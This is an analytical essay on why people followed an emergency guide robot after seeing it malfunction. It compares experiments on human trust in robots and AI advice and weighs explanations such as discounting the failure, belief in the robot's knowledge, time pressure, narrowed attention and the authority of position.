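Next, each student solved nine puzzles by picking the shape that completed a pattern. The dog answered first, by standing next to its choice. It was right on the three easiest puzzles and wrong on five of the other six, and the researchers counted how often the student chose the same wrong answer. Nobody told the students which answers were correct.

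When the dog had been inattentive, its poor performance in searching for cubes behind bushes made students less willing to copy its answers to abstract puzzles. Those two tasks are far less alike than finding a meeting room and finding an exit. People therefore don't seem to need two tasks to be very similar before they treat failure at one as evidence about the other.

Among students whose dog had been attentive, those whose dog had searched poorly followed its wrong answers about as often as those whose dog had searched well, and they reported similar trust in its abilities. In interviews, 68% of the students with an attentive but inept dog expressed high trust in its abilities, compared with 30% of those with an inattentive and inept one. Some excused the mistakes. "It was like me, I also do not get it right all the time," one said. A student whose dog had been inattentive said he had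 lost all confidence in it once it got something wrong.

Students noticed the inept dog's errors, so attentiveness did not work by hiding them. Averaged over both kinds of behaviour, their competence ratings were 5.5 out of 9 for the inept dog and about 7 for the capable one. How the students responded depended on how the dog had treated them.

Manor and colleagues interpret this as an emotional process in which attention makes up for poor performance. Part of it may be less emotional. By dancing at useful cubes and drooping at useless ones, the dog showed that it could tell them apart, a skill the search required. Students could reasonably have thought better of its abilities as a result, and some said that its responsiveness showed how sophisticated it was. The researchers had also told everyone that the dog was still in training and might make mistakes, which gave students an excuse for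 it in advance. In the most important comparison, between the attentive and inattentive versions of the inept dog, the effect on behaviour was only just significant (p = 0.05 for copied answers), although p was below 0.001 for reported trust.

The corridor robot may not have earned any such goodwill. It had led people down a corridor and taken half of them into the wrong room. Perhaps it looked attentive because it was waiting outside the door when the smoke came, but the experimenters did not test that.

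### Giving a robot a second chance

Forgiveness should appear as a gap between what people think of a robot after it fails and what they will let it do. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*. Thirty students worked with a four-legged robot on two jobs modelled on construction work. The robot had to fetch foam bricks in one and count the bricks left in storage in the other. In each job it succeeded once and then failed. After failing, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

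During the fetching job, average trust on a 0-to-100 scale fell from 76.5 after the success to 57.0 after the failure. Agreement that the robot met the needs of the task fell much further, from 86 to 41. The apology raised overall trust to 65.6, recovering less than half of the loss. Yet 90% of the students said they would give the robot another chance at a similar task, and 63% still said so after it also failed at the second job.

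These students clearly noticed the failure and almost certainly thought it relevant to a similar task. They trusted the robot less but were still willing to use it again. The corridor volunteers, who had seen one failure rather than two, might have felt the same way.

This kind of forgiveness may not carry over to a fire. The students risked nothing by agreeing to another chance. Those who preferred to use the robot for deliveries said it could correct a wrong item on its next trip, but an evacuee may not get a second attempt. All the students heard an apology before answering, so Naderi and colleagues cannot tell how many would have been as forgiving without one. In the simulated office, where survival was supposedly at stake, an apology before the emergency did not significantly raise compliance.

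### Whether discounting the failure would be enough

Even if every volunteer in the corridor completely discounted the detour, that might not explain what they did. A calculation with invented numbers shows why.

Say a volunteer starts out 90% sure that the robot is a good guide. Good guides wander off course on 10% of their trips and poor guides on 30%, so a poor guide is three times as likely to wander. Out of 1,000 such robots, 900 would be good, and 90 of those would wander on a given trip. The other 100 would be poor, and 30 of those would wander. A robot that she has just seen wander is therefore one of 120, of which 90 are good. This is Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

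P(good guide | wandered) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.75

Her estimate of p in the risk formula, R = L × p, has risen from 0.1 to 0.25. The risk of following the robot is now two and a half times what it was, but she still thinks the robot is probably a good guide.

If she had not noticed the detour, she would have stayed at 0.9. She would also have stayed there if she had thought it irrelevant, because she would then believe that good and poor emergency guides are equally likely to get lost on the way to a meeting. If she had forgiven it, she might have dropped to 0.75 and followed the robot anyway.

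She also knows another way out, which she walked earlier and which is marked with exit signs, so suppose she gives it a 0.95 chance of getting her out safely. For simplicity, suppose also that a good guide would certainly get her out and a poor one certainly would not. Following the robot then has a 0.75 chance of success if she takes the detour into account and a 0.9 chance if she discounts it. Both are lower than 0.95, so she should go back the way she came in either case.

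With these numbers, discounting the detour changes her best choice only if she rates the way she came in between 0.75 and 0.9. If she rates it higher, she should ignore even a robot that has never made a mistake. If she rates it lower, she should follow the robot even after counting the detour fully against it, so following it doesn't imply that she discounted the detour.

Different assumptions would change those limits. If a poor guide still got people out 60% of the time, for instance, following the robot would have a 0.90 chance of success with the detour taken into account and a 0.96 chance with it discounted. Discounting the detour would then be just enough to change the decision.

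In every version, the volunteer follows the robot only if something makes its exit look better than a marked door she has recently used, or if she never compares the two. For example, a volunteer who suspected that the robot could tell where the fire was would no longer have given the way she came in a rating of 0.95.

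## The belief that the robot knows more

A volunteer could have taken the robot's exit because she thought it had information she lacked. It might have had sensors to locate the fire, a map of the building, or a link to the alarm system. She would then have had good reason to prefer its exit to the door she had come in by, even though the robot had got lost a few minutes earlier.

This explains the corridor result only if she believed that the robot had such information and was pointing where it did because of it. She must also have more or less kept those beliefs after watching it malfunction, which is more plausible for some kinds of information than for others. The detour cast doubt on the robot's map, but it was little evidence about whether the robot receives a signal from the smoke detectors. Similarly, a security guard with a poor sense of direction may still have heard over the radio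 which staircase is on fire.

The belief would also change what she made of the conflict between the robot and the exit signs. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that the fire has blocked the way she came in. She assumes that the robot would always point away from a blocked route, and would point away from a clear one only one time in ten. When she sees it pointing the other way, she should raise her estimate to about 34%:

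P(blocked | robot points away) = (0.05 × 1) / (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.34

If she thought the robot had no information about where the fire was, she would expect it to point away from a blocked route no more often than from a clear one, and her estimate would stay at 5%. So when the robot and the signs disagree, which one a person has reason to doubt can depend on how much she thinks the robot knows.

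### What the belief predicts

People can also follow a robot for similar reasons without believing that it knows more than they do. Some may think that any guidance is better than none, like the maze participants who went back to a robot they distrusted. They need not think the robot has special information, and they would probably abandon it once they saw a better guide, such as an exit sign. Others may obey the robot because it is labelled as an emergency guide, which is authority of position. This differs from authority of knowledge, where people follow the robot because it seems better informed than they are.

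If people follow the robot because they think it knows more than they do, they should follow it more often when they are less sure where to go. They should follow it less often when they have good information that contradicts it, or when they learn that it lacks the relevant data.

Someone who just wants guidance should also rely on the robot more when she is unsure and less when she has a good alternative. Unlike a desire for guidance, the belief that the robot knows more can lead her past an exit sign she has seen and understood. Telling her that the robot has no connection to the alarm would distinguish this belief from obedience to the robot's role, because it would remove a reason to think the robot knows more but leave its label in place.

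### What the corridor volunteers believed

Wagner, of the corridor team, endorsed this explanation in Georgia Tech's 2016 press release about the experiment, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* He said that people seem to overestimate what robots know and to think of them as infallible. Most of the volunteers who saw the detour said they had recognised it as a mistake, so they can hardly have thought this robot infallible, but they could still have overestimated what it knew.

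Most participants said they had followed the robot because they felt it knew more than they did, or because it would not or could not be programmed to lead people astray. These are different reasons, since a volunteer can be sure that nobody would program a robot to mislead her and still think it knows no more about the fire than she does. Participants also gave these reasons after following the robot, so their answers have the same weakness as those to the trust questionnaire.

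The team varied how well the robot performed, but not what the volunteers believed about its information. Nobody told one group that the robot had a link to the alarm and another that it did not. In the same press release, Georgia Tech left it to future research to explain why people trusted the robot, and Robinette said, "We don't know why people trust or don't trust machines." Wagner's statement is therefore best read as a hypothesis that fits what participants said.

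The volunteers had one specific reason to think the robot knew more. It had been out in the corridor when the smoke came, while they were in a room with the door closed. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023) describes a procedure at Penn State without this difference. The robot led each participant to a cubicle and stayed in the same room, so it had not been anywhere else since the participant sat down. Four minutes later an experimenter set off the smoke alarms, and the robot directed the participant to a more distant, unfamiliar exit.

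In *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation*, a Penn State study with a similar design, about 95% of participants followed the robot. If that robot also waited in the room, people will follow a robot even when they don't think it has seen the danger. But participants could still have believed it had a map or a link to the alarm, and the study did not include a staged malfunction.

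### Judging distances with a robot

Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti (2021), in *Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers*, measured how much weight people give to a partner's answer when they cannot check it. Each participant saw two red dots flash one after the other on a touch screen, 8 to 16 centimetres apart, and had to reproduce the distance between them. She then saw her partner's estimate and chose a final answer anywhere from her own estimate to her partner's. The researchers defined influence as the fraction of the gap between the estimates that she moved, from 0 if she kept her own answer to 1 if she adopted her partner's.

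Each of the 75 participants thought they were working with another person, a computer, or a humanoid robot called iCub, but the same algorithm produced the partner's estimates in all three groups. Participants never found out how accurate any of the answers were. The partner's average influence was 0.35 for the robot, 0.26 for the computer and 0.23 for the person, and the robot's lead over each of the others was statistically significant. The lead was largest at the start and shrank over the 66 trials, which suggests people already had a high opinion of robots before the task.

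Even so, participants did not think the robot was better at the task than they were. They rated its accuracy at 6.2 out of 10 on average and their own at 6.4, although its errors were about half the size of theirs. If the two sets of errors were independent and had no consistent bias, participants would have done best to move about 80% of the way towards the robot's answers, but they moved 35%. A robot can evidently influence people more than a human partner does without convincing them that it knows more than they do.

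Differences between participants fit the knowledge explanation better. Participants who rated the robot or computer as more accurate relative to themselves moved further towards its answers. Zonca and colleagues found no such relationship with a human partner, and they conclude that people rely on machines because they see them as competent, while social norms also affect how people respond to one another. Participants gave these ratings at the end, though, so some may have judged the robot's accuracy by how often they had followed it.

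Disagreement had a less straightforward effect. Participants gave the robot's estimate less weight on trials where it was far from their own, as they should if they were treating their own estimate as evidence against it. But participants whose first answer was far from iCub's later gave their partner more weight than people who had the same experience with a computer or a person. Zonca and colleagues think they took the early disagreement as a sign that the robot's answers were worth using. A volunteer who doubted the exit signs because the robot contradicted them would be reasoning in much the same way. The finding is tentative because each group had only 25 people, half of whom had a large first disagreement.

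The robot may also have had more influence because only the iCub group met their partner beforehand. It greeted them, turned its head to follow their faces and reached towards a tablet like theirs. This could have made people more willing to go along with it, however well they thought it could see.

The experiment was quite unlike a fire. iCub had supposedly seen the same dots as the participant, so it could be a better judge of distance but could not have extra information. It also never visibly malfunctioned. Everyone was uncertain, but the researchers did not vary how uncertain people were, so they did not test whether compliance rises with uncertainty. They cite earlier work in which people typically conformed to robots only when they were unsure what to do.

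### A robot that contradicts someone's memory

Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should I Believe?*, looked at what people do when a robot contradicts a person's memory. They showed 176 people a video filmed from the point of view of someone who comes home and talks to a family healthcare robot. The robot says it is 4 pm and time to take medication, but the user remembers the medication is due at 5 pm. Asked what they would do in the user's place, 113 people (64%) chose the robot's time and 53 (30%) chose the remembered one.

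Participants also wrote down what they thought was the most likely reason for the discrepancy. Their choices differed greatly across the four most common kinds of answer.

| Most likely reason for the discrepancy | People | Chose the robot's time |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own mistake | 63 | 55 (87%) |
| A clock or time zone change | 16 | 10 (63%) |
| Something to do with the robot | 35 | 16 (46%) |
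| Someone else changed the information | 35 | 12 (34%) |

The knowledge explanation predicts roughly this result, since people mostly followed the robot when they thought its information was better than the user's memory, and mostly did not when they thought somebody had tampered with it. But participants chose a time before they explained the discrepancy, so someone who had just picked 4 pm may have blamed the user's memory to be consistent.

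The experiment helps to check this because it randomised how the robot replied when the user questioned the time. The robot either repeated the time without clarification or gave a detailed explanation from its records, which mentioned an iPad and the family's shared account. When the robot only repeated the time, 50% of participants blamed the user and 5% thought someone else had changed the information. When it gave the detailed explanation, 22% blamed the user and 35% thought someone else was responsible.

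If these beliefs alone determined people's choices, at the rates in the table, the detailed explanation should have reduced compliance by about 15 percentage points. Compliance was about 10 points lower, at 59% compared with 69%. That is close to the prediction, but with 88 people in each group, the 10-point difference isn't statistically significant. Wang and colleagues conclude that the robot's transparency did not measurably influence decisions, but the study was too small to show whether it had the expected modest effect.

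Believing that the robot knows more less easily explains why some people blamed the robot and still chose its time. Wang and colleagues see this choice as a sign of overtrust, and suggest that accepting an automated system's instructions takes less mental effort. But some of these people may have had better reasons. The robot-related reasons included updated settings as well as malfunctions, and a robot with updated settings could be right. An hour's difference may also have seemed harmless.

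The user's memory was not very strong evidence against the robot's claim, because the user was a character in a video and participants had no recollection of their own to check the claim against. Participants had also not seen the robot fail beforehand, so the study shows how people interpret a possible error, not whether they stay confident in a robot after a definite one.

### A crowd running the other way

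Two simulated evacuations at Penn State combined a definite malfunction with contrary information. For the first, in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, Nayyar and Wagner recruited 480 people online to follow a robot through a virtual office to a meeting room. The robot led half of them straight there and led the other half in a figure of eight around part of the office first. In pilot studies, 64% of people rated the robot's guidance as bad after this detour.

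An emergency then began, with a 40-second countdown. The robot directed participants to an exit on the right. For half of them, a crowd of animated people also appeared and ran to the left. Both exits were out of sight and equally far away, so participants could not tell which was better.

When the robot moved through the building with the participant and there was no crowd, 75% followed it after a direct trip to the meeting room and 60% after the detour. When a crowd ran the other way, only 45% and 12% did. People evidently responded to contrary information, particularly when they had seen the robot fail. The detour reduced compliance by 15 percentage points without the crowd and by 33 with it. This suggests that a malfunction deters people more when they have someone else to follow, although the difference between the two reductions could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

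The crowd's effect fits the idea that people follow whoever seems to know best. A crowd running in one direction may have seen something, and Nayyar and Wagner note that its movement gives participants information they would not otherwise have. But people also tend to follow others for reasons unrelated to information, such as social pressure. An animated crowd probably exerts less of this pressure than a real one, but the experiment cannot rule out that it influenced participants.

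Comparing this with the Georgia Tech simulated office suggests that people are much less likely to follow the robot when they can see an alternative. After a detour, 60% of people at Penn State followed the robot when they could see neither an exit nor a crowd, compared with 24% at Georgia Tech, where a clearly visible sign pointed to another exit. The two simulations differed in other ways; for example, the Penn State robot moved towards people who were not following it. Still, if participants had been confident that the robot had information the sign lacked, the sign should have had less effect. The pattern looks more like people following a robot they doubt until they find a better guide.

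Few of the corridor volunteers noticed the exit sign, so they may have been in a similar position to the Penn State participants without a crowd. Unlike those participants, they had walked in through a real door a few minutes earlier and could have gone back to it.

Another comparison within the Penn State experiment fits the knowledge explanation less well. For half of the participants, the robot stood outside the meeting room and pointed to a second robot down the corridor, which directed them onwards, instead of leading them to the exit itself. A robot that knows the way out can show it by pointing or by leading, so people who believe it knows should be about as likely to follow it in either case. Without a crowd, 27% followed the pointing robots after a direct trip and 19% after the detour, compared with 75% and 60% for the robot that led the way.

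Some participants may not have understood that they had to go from one robot to the next, and others may have thought that a robot moving towards an exit was more committed to it. Either way, how the robot gave directions made a large difference. The corridor robot also stood still and pointed, yet all 26 people in the main study followed it, so whatever made the pointing robots unpersuasive on a screen did not apply in the corridor.

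### Reasons with and without information

In the second Penn State experiment, reported in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues kept the detour and the opposing crowd but varied what the robot said. Their baseline was the 12% of people who had followed a silent robot in the earlier experiment. They tested four messages on about 60 new people each. Every message began "Excuse me, would you like to follow me", and three added a reason.

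| Message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| No message | 7 of 59 (12%) |
| No reason given | 13 of 59 (22%) |
| "because I am a robot" | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| "because I am an emergency robot" | 19 of 60 (32%) |
| "because I know the closest exit" | 26 of 59 (44%) |

They based the wording on a 1978 study by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, who found that people were more likely to grant a request that came with a reason, even if the reason contained no new information. Langer and her colleagues called such reasons placebic. "Because I am a robot" is placebic because participants could already see that it was a robot.

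The placebic reason and the bare invitation each roughly doubled the share of people who followed. If these increases are real, they seem to count against the knowledge explanation, because a message with no information about exits should not make anyone think the robot knows more about the exits. But Nayyar and colleagues acknowledge that neither increase was statistically significant. Even with the two groups combined, 24% followed compared with 12% in the baseline group, a difference that could still be due to chance (p = 0.07). The baseline also came from an earlier experiment, so the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the silent robot or the others.

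Real increases would not refute the explanation either. Someone who assumes that robots have sensors and building maps might take "I am a robot" as a reminder of that. A robot that speaks to her as the emergency starts also appears to be aware of the emergency and of her, which she had less reason to think while it was driving around the cubicles. So a message that gives no real explanation can still change what she thinks the robot knows.

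Results from the simulated office are harder to explain this way. An apology or a promise during the emergency raised compliance to about the same level as the claim that the robot's exit was closer, even though neither an apology nor a promise contains information about exits. They might have reassured people that the robot would not repeat its mistake, but that concerns its competence, not its access to information.

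The strongest evidence for this explanation is that, of the four messages, people followed the robot most when it said "I know the closest exit", and significantly more than when it gave the bare invitation. The claim was false, since both exits were the same distance away. But in Nayyar and colleagues' tests, compliance was not significantly higher than with "because I am a robot", the comparison that would show most clearly that the content of the reason mattered. The emergency label also raised compliance significantly above the baseline, although it contained no claim about exits.

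If people follow a robot because of what they think it knows, telling them how it knows should make them more likely to follow it. Nayyar and colleagues in effect tested this with another 116 people, although their aim was to compare long and short messages. The long message said that the robot knew where the emergency was, had been taught all of the building's exits, and could use its camera to work out which unblocked exit was closest. These are almost exactly the advantages that people would believe the robot has if the knowledge explanation is right. Only 39% followed this robot, compared with 42% for one that simply said it knew the closest exit.

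The extra detail could still have had a benefit of up to about 14 percentage points. People who read the short claim may also have assumed the rest, and a long message, which added about seven seconds to the evacuation, is a poor way to persuade someone watching a countdown. Even so, most people went elsewhere after reading that the robot knew where the danger was, perhaps because they had just watched it drive in a figure of eight and did not believe the claim.

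In the experiment with the four messages, 47% of people said they had chosen to use the robot's guidance, but only 38% believed it would find an exit quickly. At least 9% therefore said they had used a robot they did not expect to be quick. The 47% figure is doubtful, since only 31% ended up in the corridor the robot was directing them to.

None of these experiments included a robot that participants knew to be uninformed, so the best test of whether people follow a robot because they think it knows more or because they are obeying it has not been done. Researchers could run this test in a corridor by telling half of the volunteers beforehand, as part of a general introduction, that the robot navigates by a stored route and has no connection to the building's alarms. The robot would look and behave the same for everyone. If the volunteers who were told this followed the robot as readily as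 the rest, they could hardly be following it because they thought it knew where the fire was.

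## Time pressure and narrowed attention

Someone who follows a robot because she thinks it knows more than she does has compared it with the alternative. The corridor volunteers may not have made that comparison. They opened a door onto smoke and an alarm, saw a brightly lit machine pointing down the corridor, and perhaps simply went where it pointed.

Time pressure and narrowed attention are separate explanations for why people follow a robot they have just seen malfunction, though people often conflate them. Under time pressure, a volunteer remembers that the robot got lost and knows another way out, but thinks she has to move before she can weigh these facts. When her attention is narrowed, the stress of the emergency or the sight of the robot occupies her so much that she never notices the exit sign or thinks of the door she came in by. Wagner and colleagues mention both together when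 they write that people in an emergency may ignore a guide's reputation entirely and may also fail to realise that they have other options.

The corridor experiment may not have been about trust at all, depending on which explanation is right. If the volunteer was simply short of time, she still chose the robot over an exit she knew about, perhaps because she hastily concluded that it would get her out. If the robot's exit was the only one that occurred to her, she was hardly choosing, and so was not trusting the robot in Wagner and colleagues' sense. She was not overtrusting it either, because she never estimated the risk and so could not have underestimated it.

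Time pressure and narrowed attention also lead to different predictions. If people are short of time, giving them more of it should increase the malfunction's influence on their decision, and reminding them of a sign they have already seen should make little difference. If their attention has narrowed, extra time should help only those who use it to look around, but pointing out the sign should make some people stop following the robot even when they are in a hurry.

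### How people behave in building fires

Panic is rare in fires, although films tend to show it. Nayyar and Wagner cite the researcher Kuligowski, who found that people in emergencies tend to form crowds and follow them in a calm and orderly way. Many do not hurry at all. According to Wagner, people typically respond to an alarm by assuming it is false and doing nothing.

Some of the corridor volunteers also behaved as though they had plenty of time. Two reportedly stayed in the meeting room, and two others waited beside the robot for further instructions. Nobody had given the volunteers a time limit.

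People who don't panic may still not be thinking critically. Wagner describes evacuees as "emotional, tense, confused, inattentive, pliable", and says that they react to a robot without considering how well it performs. He and his colleagues cite earlier research in which people became passive during emergencies and accepted most instructions, and suggest that stress hormones could be responsible. A passive person would do as she was told even if she had ten minutes to decide, so passivity is different from a shortage of time, though the two are easy to confuse.

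Stress can explain the behaviour only of people who felt stressed. Wagner notes that the fight-or-flight response starts only when a person believes they may be in danger, and some volunteers said they saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger.

People tend to evacuate by familiar routes, which makes the corridor result harder to explain by either time pressure or narrowed attention. We would expect a participant with no time to think to fall back on habit and return to the entrance. Narrowed attention could have kept her from noticing the exit sign, but she did not need a sign to find a door she had used a few minutes earlier, so this explanation works only if narrowed attention also kept her from remembering the door. Even when the robot pointed them towards a dark room, most people did not go back to the entrance.

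The entrance may not have been very familiar to the volunteers. An office worker may have used the same door for years, but the volunteers had walked in once, behind a robot that they were probably watching more closely than the corridor. Those who had followed it into the wrong room and round in circles may have been even less sure of the way back. The malfunction would then have given them a reason to doubt the robot while also making them more dependent on a guide. Evacuees also tend to follow other people, and a volunteer who was alone had only the robot to follow.

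In the simulated office, few of the people who ignored the robot went back to the main entrance, which offers some support for the idea that a single trip does not make a route familiar. But most of them took the marked exit, which was in plain view, so they may have preferred it simply because it was convenient.

### Whether a time limit makes people overlook a failure

The simulations had explicit time limits, yet about half of the participants in the emergency maze stopped using the robot after it failed. This suggests that a shortage of time is not enough to make people disregard a malfunction. The evidence is weaker than it seems, however, because Robinette and colleagues had participants decide before the clock started whether they wanted the robot. Participants knew they would soon be in a hurry, but they could take as long as they liked to decide.

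The simulated office is a better test because people there chose an exit during a 30-second countdown. The robot's detour still made them much less likely to follow it. A detour also reduced compliance in Nayyar and Wagner's simulation, which had a 40-second countdown. Participants could evidently remember what the robot had done and act on it in the time they had.

Some people had time to change their minds. Wagner published a map of the paths that 60 people took in an evacuation with a crowd, and several who ended up following the crowd appear to have first set off towards the robot's exit. The time limit in the simulated office was not especially tight either. Of the 149 people who ignored the robot, only five failed to find an exit before time ran out.

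Experiments on comparing faces give a rough idea of how little time a simple judgement needs. People typically take five or six seconds to decide whether two pictures show the same person when nobody hurries them. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reviews earlier work in which accuracy was about 60% when people saw the faces for 0.2 seconds, but nearly 90% when they saw them for two seconds or had no limit. However, another experiment found that people performed better with 30 seconds than with two. Choosing between two exits is a different task, but if it takes a similar amount of time, a 30-second limit should not stop people from considering a robot's record.

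Participants in the on-screen simulations knew exactly how long they had, whereas a volunteer in the smoky corridor had to guess and may have thought she had only moments. We therefore can't use the simulations to judge how urgent the corridor felt.

Time pressure also does not seem necessary for people to comply with a robot that has made mistakes. Participants in the University of Hertfordshire's house faced no emergency, and the robot's errors still did not substantially reduce their compliance with its odd requests. But the worst they risked was a ruined plant or a breach of somebody's privacy. People might pour orange juice into a plant pot out of politeness or curiosity, but they are unlikely to choose a fire exit for those reasons. Time pressure could therefore still be necessary when a person's own safety is at stake.

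People in the emergency maze gave up on a faulty robot, while people in the Hertfordshire house did not. Robinette and colleagues believed this was because the maze participants were focused on evacuating quickly, as their survival was supposedly at risk. If so, urgency makes people respond more strongly to a robot's failure. But after the corridor experiment, the same team surmised that the time pressure of an emergency had made people more likely to trust the robot, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute.

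The two accounts are compatible if a little urgency helps people concentrate and a lot of it overwhelms them. Testing this would require experiments that increase the urgency gradually. Comparing the maze with the Hertfordshire house cannot test it, because the two studies differed in other ways. Robinette and colleagues point out that their maze was virtual and the Hertfordshire robot was real, and the participants also had different things to lose.

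### Experiments that vary time pressure

Researchers have varied time pressure within a single experiment, but usually with advice from a computer instead of directions from a robot. They had no strong reason to expect a particular result. According to *Time Pressure Affects the Risk Preference and Outcome Evaluation*, which describes a gambling experiment with three time limits, earlier findings on how time pressure affects decisions were mixed.

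In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 people estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples with help from an AI system. The researchers measured reliance by how far each person's answer moved towards the AI's, much as in the experiment with the red dots and the humanoid robot. Average reliance was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). If someone's own estimate was 40% and the AI's was 60%, their final answer would typically have been about 50% without time pressure and 51% with it. The effect is probably real, but it is far too small to explain the difference between 24% compliance in the simulated office and 100% in the corridor.

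The effect of time pressure also does not seem to come from a loss of confidence. People who were more confident in their own judgement relied on the AI slightly less, but average confidence was almost the same in both conditions. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), apparently about the same experiment, gives it as 3.65 out of 5 without time pressure and 3.63 with it.

Time pressure could lead people to follow bad advice by making them rely more on all advice or by making them overlook reasons to doubt it. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) measured how often people who started out wrong accepted correct advice from an AI, and how often people who started out right resisted incorrect advice. Time pressure lowered both figures. The paper concluded that stress had led people to rely more on the AI, but greater reliance should also have made them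 accept correct advice more often. It seems more accurate to say that people in a hurry became worse at telling good advice from bad.

If hurried people cannot tell a good guide from a bad one, a shortage of time would explain why the volunteers who saw the robot circle behaved like those who did not. It would not explain why everyone in both groups followed the robot, since two groups that ignored its record could just as easily both have followed it half of the time. The explanation also has to assume that people follow the robot when they have no time to think, but research on fires suggests that they would go back to the entrance.

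More time might make people more sceptical of advice, whether it is good or bad. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer to decide rejected more of an AI's wrong recommendations, but also more of its correct ones. They set their own pace, though, so they may have been slow because they already had doubts.

The same experiment suggests that danger could make people rely more on a bad guide without making them hurry. When the stakes were higher, participants took longer to decide and tended to defer more to wrong advice, although the increase in deference was not statistically significant. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, participants who stood to lose money spent 40% longer on their initial decision and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, but made worse use of the advice overall. The extra time did not stop people in either study from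 relying on the AI when they shouldn't have.

Time pressure can also make people miss things, so the two explanations may both be partly right. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, people searched luggage for target items, and their accuracy fell from 90.4% under low time pressure to 83.7% under high time pressure. Most of the extra mistakes were missed items, which rose by 9.4 percentage points, while false alarms rose by 4.0. A volunteer in a hurry might likewise have looked in fewer places and missed the exit sign. She was arguably more likely to miss it than the screeners were to miss their targets, because nobody had told her to look for anything.

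None of these experiments showed people a robot failing and then varied how long they had to decide whether to follow it. *Human-Robot Trust in Time-Sensitive Scenarios*, from Georgia Tech, comes closer. It used a model of people's earlier interactions with a robot to predict whether they would take its advice in a problem-solving task and a simulated drive. The predictions worked, which suggests that people short of time still draw on their experience of a robot. But the predictions became less accurate when the robot made mistakes, which is the case that matters for the corridor.

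Researchers could test whether a shortage of time makes people overlook failures by repeating the simulated office experiment with a direct route and a detour, giving some people the original 30 seconds and others ten. If it does, the 47-point gap between the two routes should shrink when people have less time. Suppose that with ten seconds, 65% followed the robot after the direct route and 45% after the detour. The experiment would then need a little over 90 people in each of the four groups, or about 370 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting the change in the gap. The original study recruited more people than that.

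### The exit sign that people did not notice

The evidence for narrowed attention is more direct. In the survey after the corridor experiment, many participants said they had not noticed the exit sign, and Wagner and colleagues report that these participants had focused almost entirely on the robot. The researchers suggest that adrenaline may make people concentrate on the most obvious way out, which here was the way the robot was pointing.

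Adrenaline may not have been necessary to narrow people's attention, since the robot was hard to ignore. Wagner thinks an evacuation robot should use movement, lights and sound to catch people's attention, because the emergency itself is distracting. He also worries people may slow down to marvel at it. Such a robot could easily draw even a calm person's attention away from an exit sign.

A physical robot may demand more of people's attention than a simulated one. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026), which studied how a group of robots should make way for a person in a simulated evacuation, cautions that people might react differently to real robots, which have noisy motors and could bump into them. The robot in the simulated office did not demand attention in these ways, and most people who ignored it easily found the marked exit.

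Researchers could separate the effect of stress from that of the robot's prominence by comparing the volunteers who felt in danger with those who did not. If stress made people miss the sign, the calm volunteers should have noticed it more often. If they missed it just as often, the robot's lights and arms would be the more likely reason.

Narrowed attention probably does not explain why everyone followed the robot. Wagner and colleagues write that many people did not notice the sign, which suggests that some did, but they give no count. All 26 people in the main study followed the robot, so any of them who saw the sign still followed the robot. Narrowed attention could explain all 26 cases only if everyone who noticed the sign was in the exploratory conditions, where three people left by the marked exit.

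The survey may also overstate how many people missed the sign. Some volunteers may have seen it but forgotten it by the time they answered, or said they missed it to avoid explaining why they ignored it. Wagner has found that recordings of people's movements in evacuations often conflict with their own accounts. If people misreport which way they went, they probably don't remember what they saw on the way much more accurately.

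Virtual reality might provide better evidence, because a headset can record where a person is looking while she decides. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) describes a system that Wagner's group was developing, mainly to create more threatening emergencies than they could safely stage in a building. They acknowledged that their earlier work had left many factors behind overtrust unexplored. If someone never looked towards a sign, we could be fairly sure that she had not weighed it against the robot. Looking at the sign would be weaker evidence that she had considered it, since people can look straight at a sign without taking it in.

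Even if she didn't notice the sign, she might have remembered the door she came in by and preferred the robot's exit, so missing the sign doesn't prove that she had no choice.

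## The authority of an official-looking robot

Some of the corridor volunteers apparently knew about another way out and followed the robot anyway. *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) reports that when the Georgia Tech researchers asked why, several people said the robot seemed more legitimate because of its large sign, which read "Emergency Guide Robot" and lit up during the evacuation.

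People may obey an official-looking robot much as they obey a person in uniform. If so, the volunteers may have followed the robot without believing it was good at finding exits.

### The steward who does not know the building

Authority of position is the standing to give directions that comes from a role or label. In practice, it is hard to separate from authority of knowledge; a firefighter, for example, normally has both.

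Suppose instead that a uniformed steward is on his first shift at a concert hall. He has no radio, and he has just asked a member of the audience where the toilets are. When the fire alarm sounds, he points to a side door. A woman who heard him ask has little reason to think he knows the way out better than she does. If she goes through the side door because he is the steward, she is responding to his position. She would be responding to knowledge if she followed a man in ordinary clothes to a different door because she knew he had cleaned the building for twenty years.

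The missing radio matters because a steward with one could be passing on directions from someone who knows where the fire is. The corridor robot may likewise have seemed both official and well informed.

The robot's position alone can explain the corridor result only if the volunteers saw the robot as official and people tend to do what someone in an official role tells them, even if they doubt that person's competence. The explanation also assumes that a malfunction makes a robot look less competent without taking away its role.

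If people followed the robot because they thought it had official authority, that would explain why the malfunction made no visible difference. It would also explain why people who had seen no malfunction went past a marked exit. The idea that people discounted the detour doesn't explain this. Fewer people should then follow the same robot if it had no label, or if someone in charge announced that it was no longer on duty. Further evidence that it was a poor guide should matter much less.

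### How the robot came to look official

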